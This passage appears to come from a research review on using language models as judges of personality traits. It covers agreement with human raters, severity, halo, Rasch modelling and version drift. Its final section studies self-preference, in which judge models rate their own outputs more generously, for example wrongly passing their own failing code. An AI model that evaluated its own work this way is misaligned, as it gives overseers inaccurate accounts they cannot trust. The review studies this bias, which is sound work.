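Other steering studies check the judge on pairs of texts that it has already scored far apart. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) showed two people pairs in which GPT-4.1 mini had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70 out of 100. Both people agreed with the judge on 91% of the pairs. Izawa and colleagues, who found 92.8% agreement, also used only widely separated scores.

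The results for individual traits rest on few pairs:

| Study | Trait | Pairs per rater | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Evil | 30 | 93% and 97% |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Sycophancy | 30 | 90% and 93% |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Impoliteness | 30 and 38 | 93% and 97% |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Humour | 30 and 92 | 87% and 86% |
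| Izawa and colleagues | Evil | 10 | 87% |
| Izawa and colleagues | Sycophancy | 10 | 90% |
| Izawa and colleagues | Humour | 10 | 97% |
| Izawa and colleagues | Passion | 10 | 100% |

The first study reports a separate figure for each of its two raters, and the second reports an average over three. Humour was the hardest trait to judge in one study and among the easiest in the other. With only ten pairs per trait, disagreement over a single pair can change the order of the traits.

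These percentages look much better than a correlation of .5, but they can describe the same judge. Suppose that the judge's scores and human ratings both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, and that the judge scores two texts *d* standard deviations apart. On average, the human ratings will then differ by *r* × *d* standard deviations in the same direction. The part of each human rating that the judge can't predict has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), which becomes √(2(1 − *r*²)) for the difference between two texts. The chance that a person puts the texts in the same order as the judge is therefore:

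agreement = Φ(*r* × *d* ÷ √(2(1 − *r*²)))

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. For *r* = .5 and *d* = 3, that value is 1.5 ÷ 1.22 = 1.22, so Φ is about 89%. The same judge agrees with people on only 67% of random pairs.

| Correlation with people | Random pairs | Two standard deviations apart | Three standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 60% | 67% | 75% |
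| .5 | 67% | 79% | 89% |
| .7 | 75% | 92% | 98% |
| .9 | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The same calculation can be used to estimate a correlation from an agreement rate. If a judge's scores for ordinary replies have a standard deviation of 20 points, a pair scored 85 and 25 is three standard deviations apart. Agreement of 91% on such pairs would imply a correlation of about .53, almost the same as the average in Contreras. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the gap is two standard deviations and the implied correlation is .69. Neither steering study reports this standard deviation, so 91% agreement is compatible with a fairly wide range of correlations.

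The checks rule out a judge that responds to something people can't see at all. They also support claims about very large changes, such as a polite model becoming openly abusive. But they provide no evidence about texts in the middle of the scale, where many practical decisions are made. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a score of 50 as the cut-off for whether a text expressed a trait strongly enough to use in building their steering directions, but their raters saw no texts that the judge had scored between 20 and 70.

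In another of their checks, GPT-4.1 sorted evil replies by motive, such as sadism or harm in the service of an ideal. It found 21 of the 28 labels that a human annotator had assigned and added three that the annotator had not. It matched the annotator perfectly on sadism but found only four of the seven cases of idealism. A judge that can recognise an evil reply may therefore be less reliable at identifying its motive.

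A more informative check would draw pairs at random, or draw some from each range of score gaps and report the results for each range separately. For example, a researcher could show people 50 pairs that the judge scored less than 10 points apart, 50 with a gap of 10 to 30 points and 50 with a larger gap. The results would show how large a gap has to be before people usually see the difference too.

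### People as the yardstick

A correlation of .5 between a judge and human readers could be poor or excellent, depending on how well the readers agree with each other. If two people rarely see the same amount of warmth in a reply, no judge can agree closely with both. A fair test compares the judge's agreement with readers to the readers' agreement with each other.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks a model to answer as a professional, such as a cardiologist. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, marked each item on a checklist as pass or fail. Three people marked the same items for 100 pairs of responses, one written with the role and one without. Over 2,443 items, the judge's kappa with the three people was .69, .60 and .70, while the kappa among the people was .62. On this task, the judge agreed with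 the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

Agreement varied widely between dimensions, which the overall figure does not show. It was high on whether the response reflected the perspective and values of the assigned role, but low on whether its tone suited the task and stayed consistent. Ji and colleagues therefore describe their results for tone but do not treat them as measurements. The same policy makes sense for trait judges, because average agreement can be good even when the judge is useless on one trait.

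Kappa can be low even when raters give nearly all the same answers. This can happen when almost every response passes, and the models scored high for tone and consistency. Suppose two raters each fail 4 of 100 responses but choose different ones. They agree on 92 responses, yet their kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce 92.3% agreement. A researcher can check for this by reporting the share of identical answers and including some texts that should clearly fail.

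The results in Contreras look better against the same benchmark. On guardedness, a second group of people's ratings would be expected to correlate .62 with the first group's, and the judges' ratings reached .63. The judges also exceeded the benchmark on responsiveness, boldness and verbosity, and fell short only on deference, with .25 against .31. They did better partly because they rated every reply, so their averages contain less noise. Three judges who rate everything can describe a model at least as well as a few dozen scattered human ratings, even if they understand each reply no better than one person does.

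For single replies, the judges' guardedness scores had a correlation of .60 with the human ratings, higher than the .43 expected for another group of about three people. For deference, the judges' correlation was .14, below the expected .20. Selecting replies by judge score may have inflated the judges' correlations, but the difference between the two traits is probably too large to depend on this.

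A judge's agreement with people can be fairly compared with people's agreement with each other only if both correlations are calculated against the same number of human raters. Suppose that any two people's ratings correlate at .30, and that a judge is as good as one more person. If the researcher compares the judge with the average of five people, the expected correlation is .45, because an average contains less noise than one person's rating. Comparing this with the .30 between individuals would make the judge look better than a human. The researcher should compare the judge with one person at a time, as Ji and colleagues did, or leave each person out in turn and compare both that person's ratings and the judge's with the average of the others.

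Matching human agreement is also easy when people hardly agree. A judge could agree with people on deference as well as they agree with each other and still predict poorly how the next reader will see a reply. In that case, researchers need to improve the definition of the trait before they work on the judge. It may help to show raters a few disputed replies, ask them what they took the statement to mean, and then split it into narrower ones, such as "The AI did not mention an obvious problem with the user's plan."

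### When agreement is good enough to use

Judges are most useful for comparing the average behaviour of models over many replies. The panel in Contreras has a correlation of .63 on guardedness, so it would put about 72% of random pairs of models in the same order as the available human ratings. The corrected correlation of .80 implies that this would rise to about 80% with unlimited human ratings. This is good enough to separate clearly different models, but not models ranked next to each other. Results for responsiveness and boldness are similar. The estimate for verbosity is less certain, and any comparison of verbosity should also report word counts. Judges' ratings of deference are not yet usable at any level of averaging tested so far.

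Guardedness is the only trait with strong support for using a model to judge a single ordinary reply. A judge could reasonably pick out guarded replies for a person to review. Letting it label individual replies as bold or deferential would be risky, because its agreement with human raters on single replies was poor for both traits.

When researchers have strongly steered a model, however, the results from Feng and colleagues suggest that a judge can score its replies one at a time on all the Big Five traits. That makes a judge suitable for confirming that a strong intervention worked. The results don't show that it could measure the same traits in a chatbot's everyday replies, where the differences are smaller. The closest evidence comes from the unsteered replies in Contreras, but the five traits there are not the Big Five. If a judge can measure any of the Big Five in everyday replies,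 extraversion is the safest guess, since readers of the *PersonaLLM* stories recognised it far better than any other trait.

Longer texts do not guarantee better agreement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues capped their texts at 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, and people still agreed with the judge when the trait was blatant, but individual readers of 800-word stories were close to guessing on four traits. None of these studies varied the length of otherwise similar texts, so there is no evidence for a minimum length. How strongly the text expresses the trait seems to matter more. Several short replies to different prompts are probably better than one long reply, because each prompt gives the trait another chance to show.

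Checking a judge properly also takes more human ratings than most studies collect. The models in Contreras had a median of 37 ratings each. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, the human averages would need about 90 ratings per model to reach a reliability of .80 for guardedness, and about 330 for verbosity or deference. A researcher with a smaller budget could test fewer traits and give each one enough raters.

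## Severity, leniency, central tendency and halo in model ratings

Most of the agreement figures in the last two sections are correlations, which can miss systematic errors in a judge's scores. Researchers who study human raters have long-established names for these errors. A severe rater gives the same text lower scores than other raters do, and a lenient rater gives it higher scores. A rater with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale. Halo, introduced in the second section, makes ratings of separate traits more alike than the traits themselves are. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920.

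### The errors in invented ratings

Suppose human readers rate the conscientiousness of five replies from 1 to 7, and three judges rate the same replies.

| Reply | Human readers | Severe judge | Lenient judge | Judge with central tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
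| Highest minus lowest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with readers | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three judges correlate perfectly with the readers, because correlation does not change with a constant gap or a narrower spread. Comparing averages shows severity and leniency, and comparing spreads shows central tendency. When a judge shows central tendency, rounding can lower the correlation slightly. If the last judge had to use whole numbers and gave 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, its correlation would fall to .89.

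Halo can be detected only when the judge rates at least two traits. In the next table, the readers' ratings of conscientiousness and agreeableness are unrelated. The judge averages the two traits to get an overall impression of each reply, then moves both scores halfway towards it.

| Reply | Readers: conscientiousness | Readers: agreeableness | Judge: conscientiousness | Judge: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
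| A | 2 | 5 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| E | 6 | 3 | 5.25 | 3.75 |

The judge's scores for each trait still correlate .95 with the readers' ratings, and the averages are right. But the correlation between the two traits has risen from 0 to .60. If a researcher retrained a model so that every reply became two points more agreeable and nothing else changed, this judge would also score the replies half a point higher on conscientiousness.

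### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model separates a text's level from the habits of whoever rated it. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used it for ratings of summaries. Adapted to traits, it is:

log(probability of score *k* ÷ probability of score *k* − 1) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

Here θ is the text's level, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is the trait's difficulty (how hard it is to get a high score on it) and τ_k is the threshold for moving up from *k* − 1 to *k*. All four are in log-odds. In this model, all judges share the same thresholds and each judge's severity is a single number, whereas the model that Choi and colleagues used, discussed in the second section, gave every version of a prompt its own thresholds.

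For example, a reply might have a level of 1.2 on a trait with a difficulty of 0.2, rated on a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a judge with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.2 − 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 3. For a judge with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5, so a 4 is about 0.61 times as likely as a 3. Repeating the calculation for each pair of adjacent scores gives the probability of every score.

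| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.87 |
| Severity 1 | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |
| Severity 0, thresholds twice as far apart | 0.1% | 6.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 3.50 |

The severe judge takes 0.87 points off this reply. It would take only 0.31 points off a reply with a level of 3.2, which both judges would score close to 5. Adding the same number of points to all of a severe judge's scores would therefore overcorrect the highest ones. The model can represent central tendency if each judge has its own thresholds. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale then has widely spaced thresholds, and its chance of giving this reply a 5 is 6% instead of 26% (last row).

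To estimate severity, a researcher needs several judges to score the same texts, and some human ratings to fix the zero point. Setting the judges' average severity to zero instead would hide any error they all share.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied how models label hate speech, using human ratings to fix the zero point of their scale. A severe rater on this scale is less likely to call a comment hateful. Severity correlated .52 with a general index of capability across 33 models, so replacing a judge with a stronger model may also change how strict the ratings are.

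The nine models in the main analysis also had thresholds in the wrong order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so some answers were never the most likely choice for any comment. The models still agreed well on these questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .76 for violence. Good agreement between judges therefore doesn't prove that they use every point on the scale as its designers intended.

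With a single θ per text, the formula treats all the ratings as signs of one underlying quality. That is reasonable for grading essays, where good structure and good grammar tend to go together, but anxiety and carefulness are different traits. For the Big Five, a researcher should give each text a separate θ for each trait, or fit a separate model per trait.

### Severity in 12 judges of essay quality

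*LLM Judges as Raters*, by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, is the most thorough audit of these errors. It examines ratings of essay quality, not personality, so it shows which errors model judges can make but not how large those errors are when they rate traits.

Sunkavalli had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 essays, three times each. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English school essays, each with scores from two trained raters. One model scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access during the study.

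On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. Llama's correlation was .50 and Sonnet's was .53, so correlations alone would not have revealed the 219-point difference between their average scores.

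Trained human raters differ much less in their average scores than model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by no more than about 1% of the scale, while the 11 model judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the essay set. Comparing the full range of 11 judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, but the model judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a matched measure of spread.

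A judge's severity also depends on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to severe, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed individual judges' severity by up to 0.8 standard deviations. A severity correction estimated with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

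The judges also seemed to compress the scale. On the Portuguese essays, their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Human scores contain errors, so the top fifth includes some essays that people overrated, and any second rater would tend to score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last, which consisted of long narratives. Central tendency therefore varies by task, and researchers have to check for it on each one.

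### Changes between model versions

Severity also changed whenever a newer model replaced an older one. In the table, a positive number means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of judge | Shift on the 1,000-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

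All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, but they had no common direction, even within the Claude Sonnet series. The largest was 13% of the scale, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If the same happened with a trait judge, a researcher who scored the same, unchanged chatbot with one version of the judge and later with the next could report that its personality had changed.

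Agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted before collecting the data that such drift would change severity and leave agreement the same. A drop in agreement can therefore be a sign that a judge has changed, but it doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more generous. It is also unclear from the study whether the shifts came from the models themselves or from the software the hosting platform used to run them.

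### A halo result that reversed

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model and looked at the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a judge repeatedly scores both an essay's grammar and its argument higher than expected, the residuals correlate.

The judges' residuals correlated .26 on average, compared with .15 for trained human raters. The difference just met the standard Sunkavalli had set in advance for concluding that judges show more halo than people. However, the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the human figure from English ones, and the rubrics differed. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score two of the English sets on the same aspects the human raters had scored.

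| English essay set | Median judge | Range across judges | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

The result reversed, and the typical judge now showed less halo than either person. The same human ratings produced halo figures between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to people alone, and between .36 and .59 when the fit included the judges. A halo figure of this kind depends heavily on which other raters are in the analysis, so figures from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether judges show more halo than people.

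### Anchor essays and separate calls

Sunkavalli then tested remedies in unplanned exploratory analyses. To correct for severity, the researcher has the judge score anchors, essays that people have already scored, and subtracts the judge's average error on them from its other scores. Without anchors, the judges' typical error (root mean square) on new essays was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A correction that also adjusted the spread of the scores reduced it to 154.

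The first few anchors gave most of the benefit. Most of the error remained, because judges and people disagree about particular essays as well as about the general standard. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. Cong and colleagues found a similar limit with 17 small open models. They removed the effects of severity, difficulty and thresholds from ratings of summaries, then checked where large errors remained. The ratings hardest to predict for the models were barely related to those hardest to predict for people, with a rank correlation of .09.

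Anchors also help monitor changes between model versions. Re-scoring the same 20 essays after an update would have detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced halo. Across six of the cheaper judges, the median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of the six. This gives only indirect support to the advice to rate personality traits in separate calls.

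### Why leniency has no single direction for traits

"Lenient" has an obvious meaning for essays, where a high score is a good score, but a high score on a personality trait can be unfavourable. A judge biased towards favourable ratings will raise agreeableness scores but lower neuroticism scores. A judge that tends to find whatever trait the prompt mentions will raise both, as the enriched prompts in Di Cursi and colleagues did. Both judges look lenient on agreeableness but make opposite errors on neuroticism.

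Stating the pole is therefore clearer, for example "0.3 points too far towards emotional stability". Asking about both poles can also separate the two tendencies. Suppose readers give a text 3 out of 5 for neuroticism. A judge gives it 3.2 for neuroticism and, in a separate call, 3.8 for emotional stability. Reversing the stability score (6 − 3.8) gives 2.2 for neuroticism. The average of 3.2 and 2.2 is 2.7, so the judge leans 0.3 points towards stability. Half the difference between 3.2 and 2.2 is 0.5, which is the judge's tendency to say that a trait is present. The original neuroticism score is only 0.2 points too high because the two errors partly cancel.

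### The direction of errors by trait

Three studies compared models' average Big Five scores with people's self-reports and described the direction of the errors.

| Study | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (trust game, six models) | Too low | Too high | Balanced | Too low | Too low |
| Marengo and colleagues (Facebook, two models) | Close | Too low | Too high | Too low | Close |
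| *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (three models) | Close | Too high | Not singled out | Too high | Close |

In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 42 students talked with five artificial agents, each with a different personality, and decided in each round whether to cooperate with the agent or betray it. Six models then rated the students' personalities from the records. Even with evidence from all five agents, scores that were too high accounted for more than 80% of the total error on conscientiousness.

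Zhang and colleagues suggest that training models to give socially acceptable answers also makes them describe people in flattering terms. This would explain the high ratings for conscientiousness and low ratings for neuroticism. It also fits older findings, summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, that models often rated people high on a trait and rarely low, or favoured desirable traits. But it doesn't explain why the agreeableness ratings were too low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the game may be the reason, since a student may cooperate out of kindness or self-interest. To test whether the training causes the flattering descriptions, they propose comparing models before and after it.

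Marengo and colleagues found that models rated agreeableness and conscientiousness too low. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* reported that models rated both traits too high from interviews. About 100 people's self-reports fell in the top third of the scale, and the models placed nearly 300 more people there. The format of the question also affected the ratings. About 400 participants gave themselves a 4 or 5 for having an active imagination, but two of the models gave fewer than 100 of them such a score, even though the models' overall ratings of openness were close to the self-reports.

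Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from differences in the people being rated rather than in the judges. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the interviewees' self-reports averaged 2.63 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness. In *From direct scoring to cue integration*, 374 people at workplace training sessions averaged about 3.6 for agreeableness and 3.5 for conscientiousness on a longer questionnaire. A judge that gave everyone 3.5 for agreeableness would look accurate on average for the trainees but about 0.9 points too generous for the interviewees.

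The trainee study also shows why errors at the ends of the scale need careful interpretation. A model's direct scores were too high for people low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, and too low for people high in neuroticism or openness. Three of these four errors make the person look better, but any judge whose scores correlate weakly with self-report will make errors of this kind, even if it isn't biased in anyone's favour. If its scores have the right average and spread but correlate only .3 with self-report, people two standard deviations below average will get scores that are on average only 0.6 standard deviations below, which look much too high.

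None of these comparisons measures severity in the strict sense, which requires other raters of the same text. When a model's rating differs from a person's self-report, the error may be in the self-report. The same problem arises with artificial subjects. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), models that had interacted with an agent rated its agreeableness more than one standard deviation above the agent's self-report. The models' ratings may have been lenient, or the agent's self-report may have reflected its personality instructions instead of its behaviour.

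Comparisons with human readers are rarer. Ikram, Du and colleagues (*Principal Trait Analysis*, 2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, rate how strongly students showed ten habits, such as asking for concepts to be explained, in conversations with an AI tutor. Its scores on a five-point scale averaged 0.56 points above one human rater's and 0.76 above the other's. The sample was only ten conversations, and the habits are narrower than the Big Five. By contrast, the judges in Feng and colleagues came within a tenth of a point of the expert average on steered text, so a judge of Big Five traits need not be severe or lenient.

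A model can also rate some writers more severely than others, as GPT-4's higher scores for women in Peters and Matz suggest. Applying the same correction to every writer's scores would not remove such a gap.

### Testing for halo and central tendency in Big Five ratings

Few studies have directly tested for halo in models' Big Five ratings. The closest evidence comes from Matšenas and colleagues, who had a model score all five traits in one call. The model's conscientiousness scores resembled its own extraversion scores more than the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores. Halo could produce this pattern, but the study had 33 participants, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

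Experiments on topics other than personality show that irrelevant information can change a model's ratings. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked a language model to assess business models and added a sentence to the prompt saying that a famous investor, a famous entrepreneur or an unknown person backed one of them. A famous name shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a general version of the test, in which the researcher calls one attribute of something good or bad and checks whether the model's rating of an unrelated attribute changes.

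Tests for halo need a more careful design when the ratings are of personality, because traits can really be correlated. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports that, among models prompted to show particular traits, low agreeableness was associated with high narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A judge that links those traits when rating such a model's text may be describing the text correctly.

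An experiment can separate halo from real correlation by varying the traits independently. For the question about trains, a researcher could write four replies, with or without the warning about the tight connection and in a warm or a curt tone. Suppose a judge gives these average scores for conscientiousness:

| | Warm tone | Curt tone |
|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Without the warning | 2.7 | 2.3 |

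The warning raises the conscientiousness score by 1.9 points, as it should, and the warm tone raises it by 0.4. Some of the tone effect may be justified, since a warm writer can seem to take more trouble. If human readers who rate only conscientiousness show a tone effect of 0.1, the judge's effect is 0.3 points larger than theirs. A real test would need to cover many questions and every pair of traits, and have the judge score all traits in one call and then each trait in a separate call.

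Researchers who already have a set of texts can have one group of readers rate only conscientiousness and another rate only agreeableness, so that no reader's overall impression can link the two sets of ratings. Suppose that, after correction for noise, the groups' average ratings correlate at .25 and the judge's scores for the two traits correlate at .60. The difference is evidence of halo in the judge. This method is weaker than the experiment because both groups may believe that kind people are also careful.

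Evidence on central tendency is just as thin. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found models avoiding extreme scores, but almost all of them concerned summaries, dialogue quality or instruction following. In work on personality, *From direct scoring to cue integration* switched from a five-point to a nine-point scale because scores in a pilot bunched at 3 and 4. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* reports a "central tendency bias", but its discussion describes the opposite, models that favoured extreme values.

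Testing a judge for central tendency requires texts that cover the whole scale, including both ends, which steering can supply. To avoid the illusion that affected the Portuguese essays, one group of readers should sort the texts into levels and a second group should provide the ratings for comparison. Suppose the second group averages 1.5 for the lowest texts and 4.5 for the highest, while the judge averages 2.2 and 3.8. The judge's averages cover only about half the readers' range. This could reflect poor judgment instead of caution, since a judge that picked scores at random would average 3 for every level. The individual scores show which explanation is right, because a judge with central tendency rarely gives any text a 1 or a 5, while one that can't detect the trait may give many 1s and 5s to the wrong texts.

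## Whether judges favour text from their own model

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text from its own model more generously. It distorts comparisons between models, unlike severity, which applies to all text. Nearly all the evidence on self-preference concerns the quality of answers, so its relevance to personality ratings has to be inferred.

### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure is the score a judge gives its own model's text minus the score it gives other models' text. This confuses bias with merit, because the judge's model may really have written the better text. A sounder measure compares judges on the same text and then subtracts the judge's usual severity or leniency:

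self-preference = (judge's score − other judges' average, on its own model's text) − (judge's score − other judges' average, on text that none of the judges' models wrote)

Suppose models A, B and C judge the conscientiousness of three replies on a scale from 1 to 7. Model A wrote one of the replies, and two other models, D and E, wrote the rest.

| Reply written by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
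|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Model D | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Model E | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Judge A gives its own reply a 6 and the replies from D and E an average of 4.5, which looks like a bias of 1.5 points. Judges B and C also rate A's reply highest, but they give it an average of 4.5, which is 1.5 points lower than A's score. A also scores the replies from D and E 1.5 points higher than B and C do, so its self-preference is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If A had given its own reply a 7, its self-preference would have been 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 point.

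The same thing happened in an experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 rated its own selections 0.67 points below the others.

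After adjusting for quality and severity, Chae and colleagues estimated an average self-preference of 0.003 points across eight judges, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. They excluded two other judges that gave almost all their ratings on two adjacent points of the scale; including them raised the estimate to 0.18. In a further analysis of all ten that let the effect vary by judge, they found no significant average effect but large differences between judges. An average near zero can therefore include some judges that favour their own selections and others that mark them down.

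### How much bias remains after controls

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't understand the question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control group to separate this from self-preference. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and had the judge choose again. They counted a result as self-preference only if the judge favoured its own inferior answer more strongly than the other model's.

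On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better choice, compared with 43% for other models' wrong answers. About two thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary error. Over 37,448 comparisons, ordinary error accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior news summaries less than it did other models' inferior ones.

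The control also changes the advice on which judge to use. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how often a judge picked its own replies with how often three other models picked them. The gap was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, and 2.1 points for the 14B version, which suggested that larger judges are fairer. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 0.5B on the same set of prompts, they found it was guessing, because it gave inferior replies a probability of about 50% whether or not it had written them. The 32B version still had a bias of 11.9 points after the control.

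Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models using pairs of replies that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They found that more capable judges were often no less biased. A strong judge makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may favour its own text.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found self-preference even when a program could check the answer. Twelve models judged whether code would pass specific tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 made few errors overall, and partly because mistakes in code from a strong coding model are harder to spot. When they looked only at tests that both GPT-5's and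 Claude Sonnet 4.5's code had failed, the ratio fell to 5.5 (interval 3.1 to 12.8).

The bias was less consistent on other tasks. When the judges checked whether replies followed simple instructions, only two of the 12 clearly favoured their own. On medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with those of a panel of five and subtracted the judge's usual leniency. GPT-5 overrated its own replies by 4.6 points out of 100, while Gemma 3 12B underrated its own by 2.1.

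These results are compatible with those of Roytburg and colleagues, who also found that some self-preference remained. Their 10% is an average over mostly older models, and individual judges can be far more biased than that.

The most consistent evidence of self-preference comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. Ranking, like comparing pairs, removes the effect of a judge being uniformly harsh or lenient. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

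Simpler measures would have misled the researchers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it scored other models' answers even more harshly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but mostly because they were good, since the other judges also tended to rank them first. Doctors had not finished rating the answers, so it is unclear whether a judge or the other judges came closer to expert opinion.

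Chae and colleagues found almost no average bias towards a judge's own model when the judges rated selections of ready-made sentences, whereas Ansari and colleagues found this bias in every judge that rated full answers. The studies used different tasks and models, but the contrast suggests that the bias depends on how a model writes and argues.

### Recognition, familiarity and style

Researchers proposed two of the main explanations for self-preference in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that judges favour text familiar to them, whoever wrote it.

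The evidence that models can recognise their own text is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones, and asked which of the ten had written each. The models were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with those two families.

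A model's internal activations may still contain information about authorship that doesn't appear in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that these activations clearly separated the models' own news summaries from human ones, though this is easier than telling two models' summaries apart.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-recognition is linked to bias by asking nine open models whether they had written each piece of code. Judges wrongly passed their own failing code 1.88 times as often as failing code from unrelated models when they identified it as their own, and 0.72 times as often when they did not. This fits the recognition explanation, but a judge may instead identify code as its own because it overrates it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models asked to find their own answer simply picked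 the one they rated best.

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the judge finds a text predictable:
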